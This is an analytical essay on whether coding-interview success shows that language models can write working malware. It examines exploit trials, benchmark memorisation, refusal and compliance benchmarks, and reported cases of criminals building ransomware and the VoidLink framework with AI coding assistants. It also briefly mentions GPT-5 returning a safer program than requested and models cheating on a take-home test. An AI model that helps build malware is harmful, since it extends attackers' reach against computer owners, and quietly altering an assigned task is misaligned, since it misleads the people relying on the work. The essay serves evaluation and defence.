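# Does passing a coding interview show that a language model can write working malware? What tests of offensive coding ability measure

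## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Much of the text they learn from is computer code, so they can also write code, and programmers use them as assistants. They also do well on the tests that technology firms give job applicants. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT "gets hired at L3", an entry-level grade for software engineers, according to an internal Google note that Business Insider quoted in early 2023, citing CNBC.

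Some people conclude from results like this that if a model can do what a hired programmer does, it can also write malware. Malware is software written to harm or misuse a computer against its owner's wishes. Examples include programs that steal passwords and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

News reports often confuse malware with vulnerabilities and exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as access to data or the ability to run code. Malware may contain an exploit, but it can do damage without one if the victim installs it by mistake. Official definitions are sometimes broader. The definition of *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes weak procedures, so it would cover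 a help desk that resets passwords without checking who is calling.

### The trial of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About a week later, CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware* reported that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer security researcher at New York University, had given it a capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle with a planted weakness that the player solves by recovering a hidden string called the flag. He chose a basic challenge, of the sort he would set students near the start of a course on vulnerability analysis. The program in the puzzle had a buffer overflow, a flaw in which an input longer than the space reserved for it spills into neighbouring memory. ChatGPT identified the flaw and wrote code to exploit it, but got the number of characters in the input wrong. Dolan-Gavitt noticed the error and asked it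 to look again, and its second answer was correct.

The trial used one puzzle and one expert, who knew when the answer was wrong. It also tested exploit writing, whereas the headline is about malware. The specialists CyberScoop interviewed judged the two differently. On malware, Dolan-Gavitt called code "very much a dual use technology", since legitimate programs also do nearly everything that malicious ones do. On exploits, Matt Suiche of Magnet Forensics said that "Writing exploits, especially modern exploits, requires the invention and use of new techniques", which he said AI could not yet do. Dolan-Gavitt expected some model to write code for real-world vulnerabilities within "the next couple years".

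### The argument in steps

The step from coding tests to malware is a common line of reasoning, and it runs like this:

1. The model passes a test that skilled programmers pass.
2. Skilled programmers can write malware.
3. So the model can write malware.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because a model can pass a test that skilled programmers pass without being a skilled programmer itself. Similarly, a person can pass a driving theory test by memorising the answers.

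A probabilistic version does better. Passing is evidence of skill to the extent that candidates without the skill would fail, and Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of skill after a pass = odds of skill before × (chance that a skilled candidate passes ÷ chance that an unskilled candidate passes)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of skilled programmers pass an interview and 5% of unskilled ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that an applicant is skilled by 16. Now suppose that a system with little general skill could also pass 80% of the time, because its training data contained the questions. A pass would then leave those odds unchanged, so it would not be evidence of skill. Employers have some idea how often unskilled human applicants pass, but the corresponding rate for language models is in dispute.

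Even the repaired argument shows only that the model is a skilled programmer. Concluding that it can write working malware also requires premise 2, which is much safer to assume for some kinds of malicious work than for others.

Several published statements come close to the argument without making it in full. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which presents prompts for testing whether coding models comply with malicious requests, opens by asserting that a coding model that complies "can return a working weapon". It assumes this ability and measures compliance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to partner organisations. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, a sceptical commentary, quotes the announcement's claim that models have reached "a level of coding capability" at which they surpass nearly all humans at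 finding and exploiting flaws. *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the dangerous skills as having "come along for the ride" while Anthropic improved coding in general.

These last two statements support the claim that models get better at hacking as they get better at coding. This trend can be real even if a coding test score doesn't show that a model can hack, because the trend doesn't specify how much hacking skill goes with a given level of coding skill. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) accepts that the improvement is presumably real but treats its cause as an open question.

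The clearest rejection comes from Marcus Hutchins, a former malware author who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017 and writes as MalwareTech. In *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023), he traced much of the misinformation to a belief that "programming consists of simply writing code". A programmer must also work out what to build, how to build it and what the design rules out. This point applies whatever the model, and it bears directly on premise 1 because a test that supplies a finished specification leaves out that work. Hutchins also wrote that ChatGPT was "simply not good at coding", which was a fair judgement in February 2023 but is no guide to the models of 2026.

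### Three meanings of "write malware"

The conclusion can mean any of the following:

- A malicious program: the model can write a program whose purpose is malicious.
- A working exploit: the model can turn a flaw in defended software into an exploit.
- A whole attack: the model can get into someone's systems and achieve a goal there, from beginning to end.

Anyone who can write a backup tool that encrypts files can also write the central routine of ransomware. Both programs list the files on a computer, read them and encrypt them. The backup tool does this so that a thief who finds the copy cannot use it, and the computer's owner wanted the backup and holds the key. One of NIST's definitions of malicious code depends on this difference in intent and authorization, describing software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that does harm. The security writer's page *What is Malware?*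 likewise ties the label more to how an attacker uses a program than to what the program can do. Premise 2, the claim about malicious programs, is therefore close to true by definition for this routine.

Turning a central routine into a finished product still takes work. When Hutchins tried to get ransomware out of ChatGPT, he obtained a file-encryption routine, according to CyberScoop's *Reality check*. But when he tried to combine it with the other features of a complete program, the model made beginner's errors, such as asking to open a file after trying to open it. Even with a decade of experience writing malware, he needed three hours to get a functional piece of code.

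Exploits have no harmless counterpart like the backup tool. A programmer writing a backup tool decides what it should do, whereas an exploit has to make someone else's program misbehave in a controlled way despite that program's defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability, which may mean searching a large body of code for a mistake, from developing an exploit for one already found. An attacker needs both skills unless someone else has already found the vulnerability.

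How much an attacker still has to find depends on whether the flaw is already known. A known flaw, or n-day, is a vulnerability that is public and usually patched, so an attacker looks for computers whose owners have not installed the patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability. For either kind, researchers usually begin with a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real, often only by crashing the program. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept does not establish that an attacker could use the bug to cause harm. Getting from a crash to control takes several more stages.

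The timing reported by Cheng and colleagues also counts against the argument. They write that the strongest models of February 2026 "could only barely develop exploits", even in simulations with most defences off. Mythos Preview then produced complete exploits for some of the most widely used software in the world. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic and are judging their employer's model, though outside academics led the work on two of their three benchmarks, and the builders of one checked the results. If they are right, models became able to write exploits dependably against defended software about three years after Google's note about hiring. Throughout that time, a model could pass at least one company's coding interview and still lack the skill that passing is supposed to show.

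An exploit developer with a copy of the target can run the exploit and see whether it works, much as an ordinary programmer runs a test, so a lack of feedback does not explain the gap between ordinary coding and exploit writing. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding assistants are a poor yardstick for security because they run their code against tests, in a setting where nobody is trying to deceive them. The paper is about defence, though, specifically deciding whether a compiled file is malicious without running it. Of the two differences it identifies, only the presence of an adversary also distinguishes exploit writing from ordinary coding.

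Much of a whole attack is not programming. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, from the Atlantic Council's research group on digital threats, groups the work under five headings: reconnaissance, gaining access, gaining further privileges and moving to other machines, impact (such as encrypting or stealing files), and evading defences. An attacker with a stolen password may get in without any exploit, and Raff and colleagues cite a figure of less than 20% for attempted breaches that used malware. An attacker can therefore carry out a whole attack with little skill at malware or exploits, while a model that is good at both could still fail to find its way around an unfamiliar network. This makes a coding score, whether high or low, weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

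To attempt a whole attack without a person typing the commands, a model has to work as an agent, running commands, getting the results and continuing over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a budget. Hugging Face complains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that people blur "harness" with "scaffold". Anthropic uses the two words for the same thing and keeps "evaluation harness" for the separate software that sets and grades the tasks. The choice of harness can determine whether a model succeeds. In one of the benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues describe, only one model other than Mythos Preview ever reached the top level, which is running code of the attacker's choosing, and it did so only inside a proprietary scaffold. Ability therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and an interview-style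 test usually involves much less of a harness than an attack would.

### Ability, willingness and uplift

A model may refuse to do something it is able to do. CyberScoop reported that when ChatGPT was asked in 2022 for an exploit that would take over an iPhone without any action by its user, it refused, saying that exploits are illegal and harmful. The refusal doesn't show whether ChatGPT could have written one, though according to Suiche it could not. Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore have to keep the model from refusing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when "explicitly directed" to do so and given network access. That finding doesn't show how the model would respond if a stranger asked for the same thing.

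Measures of willingness have the opposite limitation, because they test whether a model complies with a request for code but not whether the code runs. *Code as a Weapon* sorts thousands of requests by whether they ask for code or for knowledge, using the majority vote of five language models. A model that answers every code request could score badly on such a test even if none of its programs work.

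Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools already available. Measuring it requires a comparison. DFRLab ran a small one in June 2023 with four people, three of whom had never written code. They worked through online hacking games, using ChatGPT for some levels and Google Search for others. ChatGPT helped the novices reach working code and commands more quickly, but they were poorly equipped to notice when it was wrong. A test with four people and a 2023 model cannot settle much, but the design is the right one because it measures what the model adds over a search engine.

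Hutchins's strongest objections concern uplift, and they would hold even if the models were excellent programmers. In 2023 he observed that someone who wants malware but cannot code can find thousands of ready-made examples online, or pay a developer. In an interview for his employer, the security company Expel, published as *AI malware* (Finch, 2026), he agreed with an argument he often hears, that AI can write malware that rewrites itself because it can write code. But he said that criminals already sell tools that do this, and that modern defences watch what a program does, so changing its appearance gains the attacker little. He had also tried writing malware with AI while posing as a novice, and mostly got programs that failed. When he used his own skills, he finished the dull parts somewhat sooner. He argued that it hardly matters to the target whether the malware took "three months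 or three hours" to write, because attackers write it before they break in.

That argument holds for malware prepared in advance, but it is less convincing for the intrusion itself, where saving labour may mean more victims or fewer accomplices. In the same interview, Hutchins's colleague Aaron Walton described an attacker who broke into several Mexican government bodies with Claude's help. The attacker relied mainly on known flaws that the victims could have patched, so the model contributed little that was new to hacking. But according to Walton, it let the attacker do alone what would otherwise have needed a team.

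## What a coding interview tests, and how models came to pass it

In a typical coding interview, a candidate has under an hour to solve one or two short problems while an interviewer watches. Many employers take their problems from LeetCode, a website of practice questions. In one of these, Sort Colors, the candidate writes a program that sorts a list of 0s, 1s and 2s.

The interviewer states the whole task, knows a good answer in advance and can see within minutes whether the program works. The candidate doesn't have to decide what to build, find their way around a large codebase someone else wrote, or wait months to learn whether a design was sound. This format makes candidates easy to compare. It also suits language models, which can take in the whole task as text and produce an answer that anyone can check by running it.

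### From one line in a memo to a published test

The 2023 note about ChatGPT and level 3 came from an internal document in which Google staff compared ChatGPT with LaMDA, Google's own language model. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*, the original report, quotes a single sentence about hiring. It doesn't give the questions, the number of attempts or who judged the answers, and the note didn't state whether LaMDA would have done as well. Business Insider asked Google about the report and got no response. ChatGPT may have gone through a full set of interviews, or an employee may have pasted in a few questions and liked the answers. The same comparison included a riddle in which three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the babies' fathers then come in. ChatGPT counted five people instead of seven.

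Two years later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) described a test in more detail. The card covers the safety testing of deep research, a model that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI drew 18 coding problems and 97 multiple-choice questions from its bank of interview questions for research engineers. Deep research scored 79% on the coding problems and 78% on the multiple-choice questions. It did worse on the coding problems than o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Every OpenAI model since o1 had scored about the same on the multiple-choice questions.

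These figures are imprecise because the test has only 18 coding problems, each worth more than five percentage points. OpenAI's error margins account for variation between a model's attempts but not for the choice of problems, and OpenAI acknowledges that this can make the margins too narrow for a small set. OpenAI also gives no pass mark or scores for human applicants, so we can't tell from a score of 79% whether a model would be hired.

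OpenAI warned that a strong interview does not show that a model can do real machine learning research, because the interview questions take about an hour and the research takes from a month to more than a year. In the same system card, deep research still performed poorly on evaluations meant to resemble that research, which is the job the interview is for. If an interview score doesn't carry over to the job it was designed for, it is a weak basis for conclusions about a different job, such as writing malware.

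### Anthropic's take-home test

Some employers set a longer test that candidates do at home. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Tristan Hume describes one he wrote for Anthropic and the successive models that beat it. Hume is a lead on the team that speeds up Anthropic's programs on accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. More than 1,000 candidates have taken his test since early 2024. They originally had four hours, worked alone in their own editor and could use AI tools.

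Candidates receive a simulator of an invented chip and a program that runs on it correctly but slowly. The program follows paths down a tree of numbers. In the version that Anthropic later made public, it handles 256 inputs over 16 rounds. In each round, the program looks up a number in the tree for each input, scrambles the two together and uses the result to choose the left or right branch. The score is the number of clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps, that the program takes. A lower score is better, and the answers must stay correct.

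The chip can carry out many operations in one cycle, some of them on eight numbers at once, but the starting program does roughly one operation at a time and takes 147,734 cycles. Most of the early gains come from doing more in each cycle. Memory then limits the speed, because the chip can perform only two loads per cycle. The program makes 4,096 lookups (256 × 16), so a separate load for each would take at least 2,048 cycles. In *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*, Lorenzo Battistela describes avoiding some of these loads on the public version. The top of the tree holds only a few numbers, so his program loads 15 of them once and reuses them.

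By May 2025, according to Hume, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume wrote a second, two-hour version that started at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 met the passing threshold in under an hour.

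Hume watched that session. After the early gains, the model stopped because it had concluded that it could not get past the memory limit, which is also what most people conclude. Hume told it what cycle count was possible, and it then found the trick. Its score after two hours matched the best human score in that time, but the model had a hint from the test's author, and the person had relied heavily on an older model, Claude 4. Anthropic's engineers then found that Opus 4.5 could beat the human two-hour record when run in an internal harness.

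Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported the result as a score "higher than any human candidate ever" within two hours. According to its footnote, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel and selected among them, which a candidate working alone for two hours can't do. The same footnote states that the model matched the best-ever candidate when it had no time limit. This is hard to reconcile with Hume's statement that the best human with unlimited time was well ahead, unless the footnote means the best candidate who kept to the two hours.

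For the third version, Hume first tried a problem he had found hard in his own work, which was to rearrange a table of data on a chip without causing clashes in memory. Opus 4.5 solved that too, once it was allowed to think for longer. Hume later attributed this to training data, since engineers on many platforms had struggled with the same problem. He then wrote puzzles for a tiny, unusual instruction set, modelled on a family of programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, and his colleagues confirmed that people could still do better than the model. He regretted that the new test was less realistic than the original, which had worked because it resembled the job.

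Other employers have had the same trouble. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* reports that a coding tool could now solve most of the technical tasks in a two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes. Its author wrote a new take-home test, and Opus 4.5 solved it more or less on the first attempt.

### Is the best human still ahead?

Anthropic published the original take-home as an open challenge in January 2026 because the best human with unlimited time still beat Claude by a wide margin. Many people have tried it since. In *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, sambhavg (2026) reported a score better than Opus 4.5's best. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a public leaderboard that also lists runs by newer models for reference.

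| Who | Conditions | Cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One three-hour attempt | 1,378 | Paradigm |
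| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 | Hume |
| sambhavg | Public challenge | 1,218 | sambhavg |
| Battistela | Public challenge, with some help from language models | 1,158 | Battistela |
| Claude Fable 5 | One four-hour attempt | 999 | Paradigm |

Opus 4.5 appears four times. Its best result, with a better harness and more time, took nearly a quarter fewer cycles than the result from its casual session.

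Fable 5's 999 cycles beat both of the named entrants. Hume never published the record he had in mind, so this result doesn't show that models have overtaken the best human. Battistela was 32nd on the leaderboard when he wrote up his 1,158 cycles, so some of the 31 entries above him may also be faster than Fable 5. Not every leaderboard entry is unaided human work, since Battistela credits language models with helping him spot one kind of shortcut. Paradigm describes the model runs as single data points that others may fail to reproduce. Fable 5 may also have had an advantage over Opus 4.5, because it could have learned from walkthroughs that people were publishing by early 2026. Hume's claim about the best human therefore stands for Opus 4.5 but is unconfirmed for the newest models.

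Cheating is another reason to interpret results carefully. Two days after first uploading its public files for the test, Anthropic (2026) added warnings to them about language models cheating. Paradigm rejects entries that exploit the scoring software instead of speeding up the program. It also runs each entry on nine fresh sets of random inputs and counts only the worst result.

*CORAL* (April 2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that search together for better solutions, includes the test as a stress test. It gives about 1,363 cycles as the best known result, though sambhavg had reported 1,218 two months earlier.

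### Old questions and new ones

Language models' training data may include answers to many interview questions, since solutions to LeetCode problems are widely available online. Comparing how models do on familiar and new questions is one way to measure how much this matters.

In *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?*, Mike Mroczka reports an experiment by interviewing.io, which sells interview practice. Experienced engineers were told to rely on ChatGPT instead of their own skill in mock interviews. The interviewers did not know this. Some asked LeetCode questions word for word, and others changed them slightly, for example by adding a fourth number to Sort Colors. A third group wrote their own questions, such as finding the user with median engagement in a chat log.

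Only 32 interviews were usable. Candidates passed 8 of the 11 with word-for-word questions (73%), 6 of the 9 with modified questions (67%) and 3 of the 12 with custom questions (25%). The pass rate in the company's ordinary mock interviews was 53%. Mroczka calls the word-for-word group's advantage over ordinary candidates significant, but if the true pass rate were 53%, at least 8 of 11 would pass by luck about 16% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the gap between word-for-word and custom questions. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

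The result for modified questions suggests that ChatGPT was doing more than reciting, though nine interviews are weak evidence. The result for custom questions is harder to interpret, because nobody in the study answered custom questions without ChatGPT and the ordinary interviews mostly used LeetCode-style problems. The custom questions may have been harder for everyone. Mroczka also found that a question that looks new can be a well-known LeetCode problem with a story added. In his example, a girl called Mia has to find two numbered cards that add up to 18.

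Programming contests allow a larger comparison, because each problem has a date. A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that appeared after its training cutoff, the point where its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, a test that Jain and colleagues built from contest problems, uses those dates to separate old problems from new ones. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) reports that Jain and colleagues found memorisation had inflated scores on older LeetCode and Codeforces problems.

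*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its success rate in Java fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its cutoff to 32.8% on later ones, and in Scala from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which appear much less often in training data, the rate was already low on the earlier tasks and did not fall on the later ones. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because the training data would contain fewer solutions to memorise in the rarer languages.

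But a score can fall for other reasons. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) split a set of LeetCode-based tasks at the training cutoff of o3-mini. That model did worse on the newer half, but so did three models whose training data ran past the date of every task. Memorisation doesn't explain their lower scores, because they could have seen both halves. The paper attributes the fall to the length of the newer tasks, which had an average of 289 program steps to follow, compared with 220 for the older ones.

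A better method uses such models as a control group. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applies it to LiveCodeBench. In outline, the calculation is:

estimated effect of memory = (fall in the tested model's score) − (fall in the controls' scores)

If the newer problems are harder, both scores fall and the difficulty cancels out. For one version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, the estimate was about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1 to 12. The estimates were larger at points in April and May 2024, before the model's cutoff, where a clean cutoff effect should not appear. The paper therefore doesn't claim to detect memorisation at the cutoff, though it suggests that solutions from that spring's contests may have been in the training data.

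The evidence for memorisation is weaker still for more recent models. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of contest problems in which some of the information is hidden at the start, tested six models for it, including Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. None showed a sudden drop in performance as the test moved to newer problems. However, the check could miss a gradual effect, because it tests for a sharp change and each point it plots is an average over all problems from a given year onwards.

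Memorisation plausibly explains part of what models scored in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't explain Opus 4.5's result on the take-home well, because Anthropic had not yet published that test. Hume's explanation for the failed third version fits better. He thought the model had beaten him by drawing on other engineers' experience of similar problems, and didn't need to have seen that exact one. This is real ability, but it depends on how much people have written about a kind of problem, and it was no longer enough when he moved to instructions that hardly anyone had used. Prior exposure doesn't guarantee success either. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* tested models on problems older than their cutoffs and still found severe failures on some types of hard problem.

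### What a pass predicts about a person

Employers use interviews to predict how well someone will do the job. Hume chose a task unrelated to deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, because most good performance engineers had never worked in that field. He expected people with sound fundamentals to learn the specifics after they joined.

Hume's evidence that the forecast works is encouraging but thin. The highest scorer among the first candidates started in February 2024 and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from their first degree, with little to recommend them besides a strong test result. These examples are the firm's own recollections of its successes. The usual measure of a hiring test is its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and later ratings of their work,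 and Hume doesn't report one. He does write that scores on the newest version correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but he gives no figure.

Even an employer that calculated the correlation would have trouble interpreting it, because employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done on the job. The people hired all scored well, and among people with similar scores the test will seem to predict less than it would across all applicants.

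Interviewers' confidence can't replace this kind of evidence. In the interviewing.io experiment, 72% of the interviewers were confident in their hiring decisions, and none reported suspecting that the candidate was cheating. One rated a candidate at Google's level 5, two grades above the level in the note about ChatGPT, although the candidate had been told to let ChatGPT do the work.

Passing a coding interview helps predict how a person will do in a job because someone who programs well in one area can usually do so in neighbouring areas, and a new employee keeps learning for months. Neither is safe to assume of a model. In ordinary use, a model's trained parameters stay fixed until its developer trains a new version, so it doesn't learn on the job the way a new employee does. It can read documents and keep notes, but otherwise it must already have the specialist skill or work out what it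 needs during the task.

A model that passes a coding interview sometimes does have the skill the interview is meant to test. Opus 4.5 already knew the tricks for avoiding memory clashes, which Hume had worked out from first principles. But Hume says engineers at Anthropic still have plenty to do in difficult debugging, systems design and checking that systems are correct, which he finds hard to test objectively in a short time. An employer can expect a good general programmer hired for security work to learn the field, but would have to test a model that passed the same interview to find out whether it can already do security work.

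## Whether models write malicious programs that work

Writing a malicious program is the least demanding of the three things that "write malware" can mean. The programmer doesn't have to find a flaw in anyone's software or break into a network. Someone describes a program, the model writes it, and the claim is true if the result works. But "works" can mean at least four things:

- The code runs, which means that it compiles (if the language requires that) and starts without crashing.
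- It does what the user asked for.
- It does so reliably on computers that its author has never seen.
- It survives ordinary defences, such as antivirus software, for long enough to do its job.

An interviewer can check a solution to Sort Colors by giving it a few lists and comparing the output with the right answer. Checking that malware runs is almost as easy, except that the tester needs an isolated computer where it can't do harm. Checking that the program does what the user asked is harder, because the result is a set of changes to a computer. To test ransomware, for example, the tester has to confirm that the program encrypted the right files, left the computer able to show a ransom demand, and produced a key that restores the files. A short description leaves many of these details open, so two testers may disagree about what counts as success.

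Reliability takes more work to test. A coding problem defines every input the program may receive, but real computers differ in their settings, permissions and installed software, and a tester can try only a sample of them. A program that escapes detection today may also be detected next week, once security companies have seen a copy. Some security products compare files with known malware and others monitor what a program does while it runs, so evading one kind doesn't show that a program would evade the other.

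### Benchmarks of compliance

Many benchmarks of malicious coding avoid these difficulties by recording only whether the model complied with the request. An early one, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, they complied with 53% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

A language model graded each reply on whether it would help an attacker. The benchmark's builders report that 94% of the replies it flagged as malicious were malicious, and that it caught 84% of the malicious ones. If those rates held throughout the test, the true compliance rate would be nearer 59% than the measured 53% (53 × 0.94 ÷ 0.84). Even a perfect grader of this kind could not show that the code ran, because it only reads the reply.

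*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* also found that models with higher coding ability complied more often. This shows only that the models that were better at coding in 2023 were more willing to help, or that their help looked more convincing to the grader. Their malware may have worked no better, so the finding doesn't show that a model that passes a coding interview can write working malware.

*RMCBench* (2024) gave 473 prompts to 11 models, which refused 28.71% of them on average. The models refused 40.36% of requests to write code from a description, but only 11.52% of requests to translate or complete malicious code supplied in the prompt. A model that complies with a request may still be unable to write the program itself, because it can translate existing malware without working out how to build it.

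Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public sets of prompts for measuring refusal, including these two. They warn against comparing refusal rates between sets, which range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and classify malware differently. None of the thirteen sets includes Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several judges beyond chance, or a similar statistic for its refusal labels, so readers can't tell how often judges would disagree about whether a reply was a refusal.

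The mix of requests also affects the refusal rate. In an unpublished comparison by Young and Moody, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for information about harmful software. Their refusal rates were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower for matching requests for a program, depending on the model. A benchmark with more requests for information would make the same model look safer. Young and Moody reviewed only benchmarks that score refusal, so their review doesn't show how many other benchmarks run the code.

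### Trials that ran the code

Counting how many programs compile is a first step beyond counting refusals. *MalGEN* (2025), a paper on generating malware for research, describes a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to generate 400 malware variants, including ransomware, worms (which spread by themselves from one computer to another) and keyloggers (which record what a person types). Only 211 of them, about 53%, compiled into executables. A program that compiles may still do nothing useful when run, so this figure is best treated as an upper limit on the share that worked.

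*The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), from the security company Netskope, reports a stricter test. The researchers wanted to know whether malware could carry very little code of its own and get the rest from a language model while running on a victim's computer. They first got GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to produce malicious code, then tested whether the models could write one small component that worked reliably.

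The component was a script that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Security analysts often open suspicious files on virtual machines, so some malware stays inactive there. Netskope ran the models' scripts on a VMware Workstation virtual machine, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud desktop and a physical computer. A script passed if it didn't crash and gave the right answer.

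| Where the script ran | Right answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware Workstation | Virtual | 12/20 | 10/20 | Not given |
| AWS cloud desktop | Virtual | 2/20 | 3/20 | 18/20 |
| Physical computer | Not virtual | 18/20 | 18/20 | Not given |

The high scores on the physical computer are weak evidence of skill, because a script that always answered "not virtual" would score 20 out of 20 there. The virtual machines were a better test. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on VMware Workstation, which Netskope describes as predictable and well known. They nearly always failed on AWS. Netskope concluded that the models' code was too unreliable for attackers to use.

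That conclusion was already dated when Netskope published it in November 2025, since GPT-4 was more than two years old. GPT-5 scored 18 on AWS to GPT-4's 3, a gap too large to be luck. But Netskope gave no result for GPT-5 on a physical computer, and a script that always reported "virtual" would have passed every time on AWS. The test also covered only one component, which is harmless on its own, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could write a complete malicious program.

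When Netskope asked GPT-5 for openly malicious code, the model didn't refuse, but it wrote a safer program that did not do what Netskope had asked. A compliance benchmark could easily misclassify this reply. Such a program could run perfectly and still be useless to an attacker.

### Malware on sale

A model can help criminals who prepare malware in advance even if its first attempt fails, because they can run each version, show the model what went wrong and ask for another. The evidence about this practice comes mostly from companies that investigate attackers, and it is probably skewed. Check Point Research (2026), part of a security company, notes in its annual AI security report that a model's involvement is often invisible in the finished program. The known cases are therefore largely those in which the model's developer could examine the attacker's account or the attacker left traces.

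Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK-based seller who used Claude to develop ransomware and advertised it on criminal forums from at least January 2025. The seller priced the ransomware at $400, a kit that included a console for managing victims at $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software at $1,200.

Anthropic runs Claude, so it could investigate how the seller had used the model. It concluded that the seller appeared unable to write the encryption or fix technical problems without Claude. The seller contributed by continuing to direct Claude as the program became more complex, and by packaging and marketing the result.

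If Anthropic is right, someone with little technical skill obtained a complete malicious program, much more than Hutchins got when he posed as a novice. But a user's requests don't reveal everything the user can do, since skilled programmers also hand over work they could do themselves. Anthropic's analysis found the ransomware capable but named no victims and gave no sales figures, so it is hard to tell how reliably the program worked on strangers' computers.

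The same report describes North Korean workers who used false identities and Claude to pass technical interviews and hold remote programming jobs. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to write or debug code without the model. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with having a job, and 61% of their activity was frontend development, which means building the parts of websites and apps that users see.

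According to Anthropic, the work satisfied the employers, which provides an outside check on the code. A model that helped people pass an interview could also do much of the ordinary programming that followed. Anthropic reports no comparable check on the ransomware, such as a buyer's experience with it.

### Malware from skilled developers

Some people who used models already knew a lot about malware. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood how Windows works internally but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products, within two hours of Claude producing the code. The uploads came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the developer might be using the malware against victims. Malware developers also upload their own programs to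 check whether antivirus products detect them, so the uploads don't prove that anyone's computer was infected.

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes more fully how a person and a model divided the work. VoidLink is a framework for controlling computers after a break-in, with parts designed for cloud systems. Its developer, probably one person, started work in late November 2025 with an AI coding assistant. The developer seems to have given the assistant a small existing codebase and a file describing the intended design. The assistant then drew up a plan for three teams and wrote the code in stages.

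The plan presented the project as about 30 weeks of work. A test report dated 4 December, a week after the earliest planning document, recorded a functioning program with more than 88,000 lines of code. Line count doesn't measure quality, and a project's own test report isn't independent evidence that the program works. But Check Point studied the malware itself and was struck by how mature and functional it was. Check Point reported no victims.

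The evidence that a model wrote VoidLink is unusually good. The developer left planning files and source code in an open folder on a server, and the code closely followed the rules in the planning files. Check Point then gave the plan to a model and had it build the program stage by stage. The new code resembled VoidLink in structure and content.

Check Point's replication resembles a controlled test, but it started from a detailed specification, so, like a coding interview, it left out much of the work of deciding what to build. The developer still had to test the program, fit the parts together and refine the plan, which would be difficult for someone who didn't know what good malware should do. Check Point therefore presents VoidLink as a warning about capable developers, unlike earlier cases of AI-generated malware, which mostly involved inexperienced developers or copied existing tools.

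### Inferring authorship from the code

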